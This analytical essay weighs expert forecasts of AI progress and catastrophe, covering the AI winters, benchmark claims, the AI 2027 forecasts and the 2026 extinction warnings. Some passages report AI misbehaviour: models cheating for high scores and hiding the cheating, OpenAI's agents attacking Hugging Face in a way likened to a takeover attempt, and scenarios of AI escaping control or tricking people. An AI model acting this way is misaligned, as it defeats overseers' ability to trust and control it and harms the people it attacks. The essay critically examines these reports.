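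When experts disagree about AI risk, an outsider has little reason to trust only one of them. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0 and another at 25 per cent, and you have no other information. To put it below 1 per cent yourself, you would have to be more than 96 per cent sure that the first expert is right. If the estimates were instead 10 and 99 per cent, you would have to be about 90 per cent sure that the pessimist is right to reach 90 per cent. Credentials, interests and track records don't justify that much confidence in anyone on this subject, so an outsider who relies only on experts has no good reason to be nearly certain of either survival or doom.

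The middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent, and the true risk could lie outside that range because the experts may share the same errors. An outsider can still ask whether a decision depends on where in the range the risk lies. Requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour in their systems is probably sensible at both 1 and 25 per cent. Halting development for decades is much harder to justify at 1 per cent than at 25, so anyone who supports or opposes a long halt needs a better argument than a survey median.

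## Has AI been oversold, and then written off too soon?

Funding for AI has collapsed at least twice, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Both of these AI winters followed a similar pattern. Researchers made a real advance, and they or their sponsors promised far more than it could deliver. When the promised machines failed to appear, sponsors and customers withdrew their money and attention, and many experts concluded that the approach had failed for good. Leading researchers made some of the worst judgments in both directions, so this history is a useful test of how far to trust expert opinion about where AI is going.

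### From the perceptron to the Lighthill report

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about 50 attempts, a computer simulating it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

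A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When the output is wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights. This was an advance because the machine learned from examples, so nobody had to program the answer. But Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that a single layer of such units can't learn some very simple tasks.

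One example is recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. It must answer "no" when both inputs are off, so t can't be below 0. It must answer "yes" when either input alone is on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the unit also answers "yes" when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

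A second layer of units solves this problem, but in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train one. Minsky and Papert reported an intuition that adding layers would lead nowhere, though they considered the question worth investigating. Many people treated this guess as part of the proof, and most researchers and sponsors lost interest in neural networks.

Researchers who programmed explicit rules of reasoning were just as confident as the Navy had been. By 1956 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do.

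In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's AI research. He found that no part of it had made the major impact researchers had promised. One reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has to search 100 sequences for a two-step problem but 10 billion for a ten-step one, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. Lighthill was right about the programs of his time. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities, and American military sponsors also cut funding that decade.

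### The panel of 1984

Money returned to AI in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021) tells a popular story about how this boom ended. At the AAAI's 1984 meeting, Minsky and Roger Schank warned business leaders that enthusiasm was out of control and that disappointment would certainly follow. Three years later, the billion-dollar industry began to collapse.

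The published transcript of the panel, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), however, does not list Minsky among the panellists, and most of those who spoke did not expect a collapse. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case in which the big military and Japanese projects fail, every start-up goes bankrupt and researchers rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He then said he didn't think this, or even a milder version, was very likely.

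Schank was the most worried, because large companies were setting up AI groups with staff who had barely studied the subject. He expected these groups to fall short, and the companies' presidents to complain to senior people at the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research. He also admitted that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do everything he promised in ten years, but he did not manage it.

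Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected many failures and a "shakeout" among companies that sold expert systems and specialised AI computers, but thought that government funding would probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. John McDermott, who had built one of the few commercially successful expert systems, doubted that the field would lose its funding because of disappointment. He argued that people who got a useful program that fell short of their hopes would simply become better informed. When an audience member asked for other recent successes, he named several systems but couldn't say how widely companies used them or how much money they saved.

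In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and could do the same work. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and prone to errors in cases their rules did not cover. DARPA cut its AI budget, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. Ohlander had been right about the companies but not about the funding. Drew McDermott had described the coming winter quite accurately while calling it unlikely. The panel therefore shows that AI researchers saw the danger of inflated expectations, but it is poor evidence that they knew what would happen.

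Hype was also not the only cause of the winters. Cheap workstations would have hurt the makers of AI computers even if nobody had exaggerated. Nor do the winters fully fit the chain reaction that A Medley of Potpourri describes, in which pessimism spreads from AI researchers to the press and then to funders. In 1973 the decisive pessimist was an outsider whom a funder had appointed, and the panellists of 1984 were mostly optimists.

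### What the pessimists got wrong

The worst mistake was about neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributes to an error, so that all the weights can be adjusted. The networks still needed far more data and computing power than anyone had. In 2012 a network from Hinton's group won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Today's language models are also neural networks, and companies train them with backpropagation.

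A year before that contest, some of AI's founders were still pessimistic about the field. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) describes a panel at which Minsky and others harshly criticised the previous few decades of AI research. Minsky asked why nobody could send a robot to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. The panellists did not declare AI impossible, and they wanted researchers to return to the curiosity-driven style of the early years. But they gave little sign of expecting that the approach Minsky had helped to discredit would transform the field within months.

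Speech recognition took a similar path. In *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026), a veteran of the field recalls that in the 1990s he and his colleagues thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they went on thinking so for decades. Bill Gates's public predictions for when speech recognition would go mainstream included 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty years and a completely different technology. An investor who believed the predicted dates would have lost money, and an investor who concluded from the missed dates that people would never talk to computers might have lost money too.

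AI research also produced useful work during the winters. *Artificial Intelligence*, a trade article on the AAAI's 1994 conference, mentions machine translation that worked well on restricted texts such as company manuals, and a program that coached children in reading.

This history doesn't make an abandoned idea likely to succeed. We remember neural networks because they came back. Expert systems never became a route to general intelligence, and Schank was right when he told a property developer in 1984 that he didn't much believe in them. The evidence against the perceptron of 1958 and the search programs of 1973 was also good. The pessimists were wrong to assume that the limits of small networks and slow computers would also apply to large networks and fast computers.

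### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of AGI

The current wave of AI has produced promises as grand as the Navy's. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article carried in Greek by Insider.gr. Much of the excitement concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles, all of which people can solve without instructions.

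The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both are for the same model, but with different harnesses (the software that passes the puzzle to the model and manages what it remembers). The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the higher one comes from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

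Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is the right one for comparing it with its rivals, while the 99.9 per cent is a reasonable measure of what OpenAI's whole system can do. Comparing the 99.9 with another model's score on the standard harness would oversell Astra. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test is accurate only for the system with OpenAI's own features.

Even a perfect score would not establish AGI, and the foundation says it is not claiming that it would. AGI means matching people across most intellectual work, and a set of puzzles covers a small part of that. Progress can also be uneven. In December 2026, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* to be more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is one blogger's impression, but it suggests that intelligence on tests and usefulness at work are different things.

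### More code, few extra products

Programming is AI's most obvious commercial success, and the field where it is easiest to compare activity with results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases). Some of the extra code may improve existing products in ways that a count of releases misses. But people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it.

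Measures of activity also need care. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found that days of unusually high output by a single contributor became much more common between late 2025 and June 2026. It warned that this falls short of causal evidence because it had to use language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

The gap also appears inside the leading companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The testing organisation METR, which gathered these answers in informal polls and interviews, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A company could not honestly cite the employees'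 answers as proof that AI research is moving 12 times as fast, but even a doubling would be a very large change, if METR's estimate is correct.

### Grading AI 2027

The most influential forecast of such an acceleration is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In one ending, they kill everyone by 2030.

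Readers often took *AI 2027* as its authors' best guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, explains that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. A specific prediction is less likely to come true than a vague one, but it gives people something to examine. The story's dates matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but by publication his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* advised readers to treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that events should move more slowly about four times out of five.

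*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, which the project later revised to closer to 75 per cent. The result also depends on how the grades are combined. The 65 per cent figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent. The project prefers the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

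The individual results vary a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the story had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the predicted 18 billion. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars about four months later than in the story.
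- The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the expected pace according to the authors' 2025 model, or 0.66 times according to the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- The leading American companies were within two months of one another. In the story, the leader was three to nine months ahead.

The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out a figure of 17 per cent in this category. One of the graders replied that the figure was low mostly because they had reduced their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. That is a fair explanation, but it means the authors had overestimated AI's usefulness at the start of their story.

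If the 65 per cent pace had continued, the takeover of AI research that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected it somewhat later still, because they thought companies' computing power and staff would grow more slowly. *AI 2027* did about as well in its first year as its authors could reasonably have expected of a fast scenario, but its 2027 date for the takeover looked too early.

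### Two years of changing dates

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved back and forth since then. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the early ones, and the later ones come from the group's regular updates. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" would let a company do without human researchers.

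| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Some journalists treated the move to later dates as a retreat. In January 2026 eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, which was Lifland's median, not Kokotajlo's. The forecasts had moved later, but by April AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved them earlier again, and in August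 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

The large change came in November, after METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company has roughly doubled its pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless progress is deliberately slowed, and they put AI's effect on the speed of research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. This was the measure on which the story had scored worst.

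Their reasoning starts from two of METR's numbers. Scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of

1 + 0.80 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Both numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Using 1.4 in the formula lowers AI's contribution from 1.7 to about 1.3. The faster pace is also much harder to see without the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was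 one jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says publishing the details would help others go faster. The result is more credible because METR took no payment from Anthropic and its staff had not expected to find so much acceleration.

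Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model, from less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 per cent. A result that unexpected is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to suspect the measurement. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had published quickly and might have made errors, and most of their simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is more confident than that evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi, who is very worried about AI, puts the chance of the same milestone at somewhat under 50 per cent for 2027 and thinks some people are overreacting.

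Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6 per cent chance to Anthropic's earlier prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. That milestone is more demanding than the AI Futures Project's and has an earlier date, so both forecasts could be reasonable.

### The wall of 2022 and the disappointment of 2025

People have also been quick to declare the present wave over. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It opened with a real case of overselling, Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because neural networks would soon do their job better. Marcus argued that making networks larger would not make them reliable or give them real understanding, and that they needed to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 the following March. Marcus can point out that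 these systems still made things up, and that later ones do rely on conventional software such as calculators and code. But readers who took the title as a forecast of slower progress were badly misled.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent months raising expectations. He compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Users found that it made silly mistakes and complained that OpenAI had removed older models they liked. The launch presentation included wrongly drawn bar charts. Within days, the New Yorker ran an essay by Cal Newport titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* In December, MIT Technology Review called the change of mood "the great AI hype correction of 2025".

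The disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor measure of technical progress. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing programming tasks that take a skilled person 214 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than six months earlier. METR later found that its method had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, but the task length had still nearly tripled after that correction. GPT-5 seemed like a small step partly because people compared it with the latest of several improved models that OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

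Some people also concluded that there was no more reason to worry about AI. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that they had assumed one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were close in ability. He was right that they were close, as the grading of *AI 2027* later confirmed. But several companies can build dangerous systems at about the same time, and fears about misuse or loss of control don't depend on one company being far ahead. Slower progress would give people more time to deal with these dangers, but it wouldn't show that they are imaginary.

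The slower pace did not last. When FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, which Astra achieved with the standard harness.

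The public mood changed just as much. According to Insider.gr, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and insiders issued their warnings in September. Neither a weak product launch nor these later events proved whether the most pessimistic forecasts were right.

### How much one launch can tell us

We can estimate how far a disappointing launch should change somebody's mind. Suppose we initially put the chance that AI progress has stalled at 20 per cent. Suppose also that the next big launch has an 80 per cent chance of being disappointing if progress has stalled, and a 40 per cent chance if it hasn't, because companies may still promise too much, release things too early or focus on making a model cheaper.

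Now imagine 100 such situations. Progress has stalled in 20 of them, and 16 of those 20 lead to a disappointing launch. In the other 80 it has not stalled, and 32 of those lead to a disappointing launch too. Of the 48 disappointments, 16 come from a stall:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%.

The launch should therefore raise the chance of a stall from 20 to 33 per cent, a substantial change that still leaves a stall less likely than not. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, a disappointing launch would have to be 76 times as likely if progress had stalled as if it had not. Companies making good progress could then disappoint people only about once in 95 launches, which anyone who has followed the industry would find hard to believe.

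The same numbers apply to an impressive launch. If every launch that does not disappoint counts as impressive, 4 of the 52 impressive launches come from a stall, so the probability of a stall falls from 20 to about 8 per cent. Someone who saw a disappointing launch and then an impressive one should end up at about 14 per cent, if the second result does not depend on the first. A person who announced the end of AI after GPT-5 and the arrival of AGI after Astra would have changed their view far too much both times.

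Overselling makes launches less informative. If a company inflates its promises so much that 70 per cent of its launches disappoint people even when its research is going well, a disappointing launch raises the chance of a stall only from 20 to 22 per cent. Similarly, a company that can choose among several test set-ups may look impressive even during a stall. If it manages this half the time, rather than the fifth of the time assumed above, an impressive launch lowers the chance of a stall only to 17 per cent. Independent tests that hold every company to the same conditions are therefore more useful.

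These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about them, but writing them down makes it clear which assumption somebody would need to defend. They also show that an impressive launch is evidence against a stall but much weaker evidence for AGI, since nearly everyone who expects steady progress without AGI also expects impressive launches.

### Which sceptical claims still stand

Marcus has made more specific predictions than most sceptics, so his record is easier to check. In 2023 he warned that OpenAI would lose its lead and face price wars because AI companies were all using similar methods and data. That prediction has held up well. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) points to lower prices and stronger competition. The AI Futures Project, whose views about AI's future are very different from his, also found the leading companies closer together than it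 had expected.

He also suggested in 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. OpenAI's revenue shows he was wrong if he meant that few people would pay for it, but he may still be right if he meant that companies would struggle to make a profit. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models alone cost 10 billion dollars to develop, and running such models is expensive too. Investors can also lose a great deal on technology that works, as they did in the railway mania and the dot-com bubble. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had failed, and high revenue is weak evidence that it will soon reach AGI.

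Marcus's complaint about reliability is partly right. He says that many studies find little return on companies' spending on AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* gives him some support, since the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37 per cent. Marcus concedes that the systems may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. This is much more modest than the claim that deep learning has hit a wall, and it is better supported. He weakens his case by adding that nobody will be surprised if AI-written code turns out to have caused a recent Microsoft outage, because lack of surprise is not evidence that it did.

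Sceptics are also right that AI systems' abilities remain uneven. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi wrote that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but also called AI systems remarkably bad at writing. If the proof holds up, the claim that such systems can only repeat what they have read is no longer credible, though they could still be a long way from matching people at everything.

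Optimistic forecasters have also made mistakes in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. Their forecast of the leading companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overestimating benchmark scores should not much change the views of forecasters as a group. It points out that someone can expect AGI late and still expect rapid gains on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the abilities that matter.

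LeCun and most respondents to the AAAI's survey think that scaling up current methods is unlikely to produce AGI, and nobody has yet refuted this view.

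## Are warnings of catastrophe overstated?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

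Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) presented the field's leading figures as supporting Coxon.

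Coxon and Hubinger were warning about a future system that emerges when AI improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Hubinger said that "the risk from present models is low", as NDTV reported, and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction right now, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

At the end of September, Palisade Research released filmed interviews with laboratory staff. It recorded 22 people and published 12 of the interviews, and it concedes that the sample is not representative. SMARTmania notes that the only interviewee from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who left the company in 2022 and founded Palisade. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his view that there was now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control and that the field needed people to explain it to the public, an effort the interviews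 are part of.

Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" also covers people who disagree with him. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic want to halt all training of new models, while others are sure humans will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes.

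### Can anyone test the prediction?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Scripps News illustrates the problem by comparing warnings about AI with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. A reporter can ask whether his company has a lander or a vehicle that could make the journey, but questions about how AI would kill everyone get much vaguer answers.

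Her objection is strongest against the argument that the details don't matter. Nate Soares says he fears an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and devise weapons of its own. If a clever enough machine could get around any obstacle a critic names, then no fact about the world counts against the prediction. Soares and others sometimes compare the situation to chess, where we can be sure that a strong program will beat us without knowing which moves it will play. But we know this because chess programs have won many games, and because they start with a full set of pieces. A beginner with a queen and two rooks can beat the best program if the program has only a king. Critics are asking what resources an escaped AI system would have in place of chess pieces.

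Other warnings are easier to test, though only in part. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and the word "could" makes that impossible to refute. Christiano has been more definite. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Suppose that the year passes with no slowdown and no such system. A sceptic who had put the chance at 1 per cent would have given this result a probability of 99 per cent, and Christiano would have given it 67 per cent, so it favours the sceptic by

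0.99 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5 to 1.

One failed forecast of this kind should therefore damage Christiano's credibility only slightly, but several in a row would damage it badly.

People can also test the reasons behind a forecast before its deadline. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which Christiano claims that companies' training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, he says, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. Other researchers can check these claims by repeating such experiments. He also argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Sceptics doubt that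 AI systems would do either, so the attack is good evidence that AI systems can work together to break rules but weak evidence that they will want power.

Khlaaf's standard also applies to reassurance, because the researchers who are certain that humans will always control AI can't test that belief on a superintelligence either.

### From a computer to a pathogen

In one common scenario, an AI system wipes out humanity with an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that inventing a lethal design is only the first step. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The parts have to go together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and one mistake ruins the result. If this were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too.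 He adds that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet, but such weapons are rare because governments control the materials.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing the virus, since researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory and need no human accomplice. Both replies are about who does the work, but Xing's point is that the work usually fails, whoever does it. Answering that point would require explaining how an AI system could succeed without years of trial and error.

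The history of chemical weapons gives some support to both sides. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own production plant, and government controls failed to stop it from releasing the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed about a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. Better advice might have made it much deadlier, which is why AI developers worry about helping novices.

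On nuclear weapons, Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. The case shows that an attacker needs physical access but can get it by persuading or tricking somebody into carrying the drive.

Xing and Khlaaf make a strong case against the view that AI could easily cause human extinction once it is clever enough. Their case is weaker against the claim that AI could help people cause a catastrophe, since a virus could kill millions of people without causing extinction.

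### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world slowly, as electricity did. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since people there will demand the most proof that it works.

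They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. A highly capable AI system has no authority over a bank or a power station until somebody grants it, and people normally want to see it succeed at small tasks first. If a robot robbed a shop because its owner had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, the owner would get rid of it long before anyone let it run a factory. On this view, a catastrophic loss of control is speculative, and governments should concentrate on helping society withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

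But slow adoption protects us only from dangers that come with adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, although no bank or factory had put them in charge of anything. AI companies can also use their systems for their own research immediately, and METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack was an ordinary security failure that better isolation would have prevented. They can also point out that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit has not risen, as their theory predicts. Their essay is more convincing about the economy than about what might happen inside an AI company.

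The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the danger comes from one narrow type of system. He explains in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that an AI agent is a conventional program that repeatedly describes its goal and situation to a language model, asks what to do next, and does it. Millions of programmers use such agents every day. He says OpenAI checked tens of millions of records from its coding agents and found no serious incidents. The agents that attacked companies in the summer were different because they had hacking tools and few restrictions, and ran for long periods without supervision.

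Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, although he expects dangerous ones to do serious harm. He proposes that companies stop building the dangerous ones, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue. He is right that nobody is forcing companies to remove the restrictions on their agents. But the companies want agents that can do AI research for days at a time, so long unsupervised runs are probably worth more to them than he assumes.

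### Is the fear advertising?

Critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. They add that strict regulation would suit the largest companies, which can afford to comply while new competitors can't. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

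Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and his circumstances support him. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He had worked there for four months, and employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hubinger, who wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", still works at Anthropic, so he can't offer the same evidence.

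The staff Palisade interviewed also insisted that they were sincere, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her, Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports.

A common objection is that people who truly feared extinction would stop building AI. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives three reasons why they might continue: they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building some, and they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build them first. These reasons may be convenient, but people can still sincerely believe them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind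 says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk.

Anthropic also planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning seems unlikely to attract buyers, but it is also weak evidence of sincerity, because companies routinely list even unlikely risks in investor documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

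The strongest evidence against the idea that these warnings are advertising comes from university researchers, who have no product to sell. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, both they and researchers in industry gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of at least 5 per cent. Companies may still exploit the fear, since they can benefit from warnings that their employees make honestly and can decide when to give those employees a platform.

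People who sincerely warn of catastrophe can still be wrong. Samuel Marks, who works on the supervision of AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees there are generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). They may worry more because they know more. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with a strong emphasis on safety, may also have hired worried people first and promoted those who share its outlook.

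We could judge the warnings better if insiders showed us what they have seen. Forlini complains that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, noted that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he believes, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether he is right.

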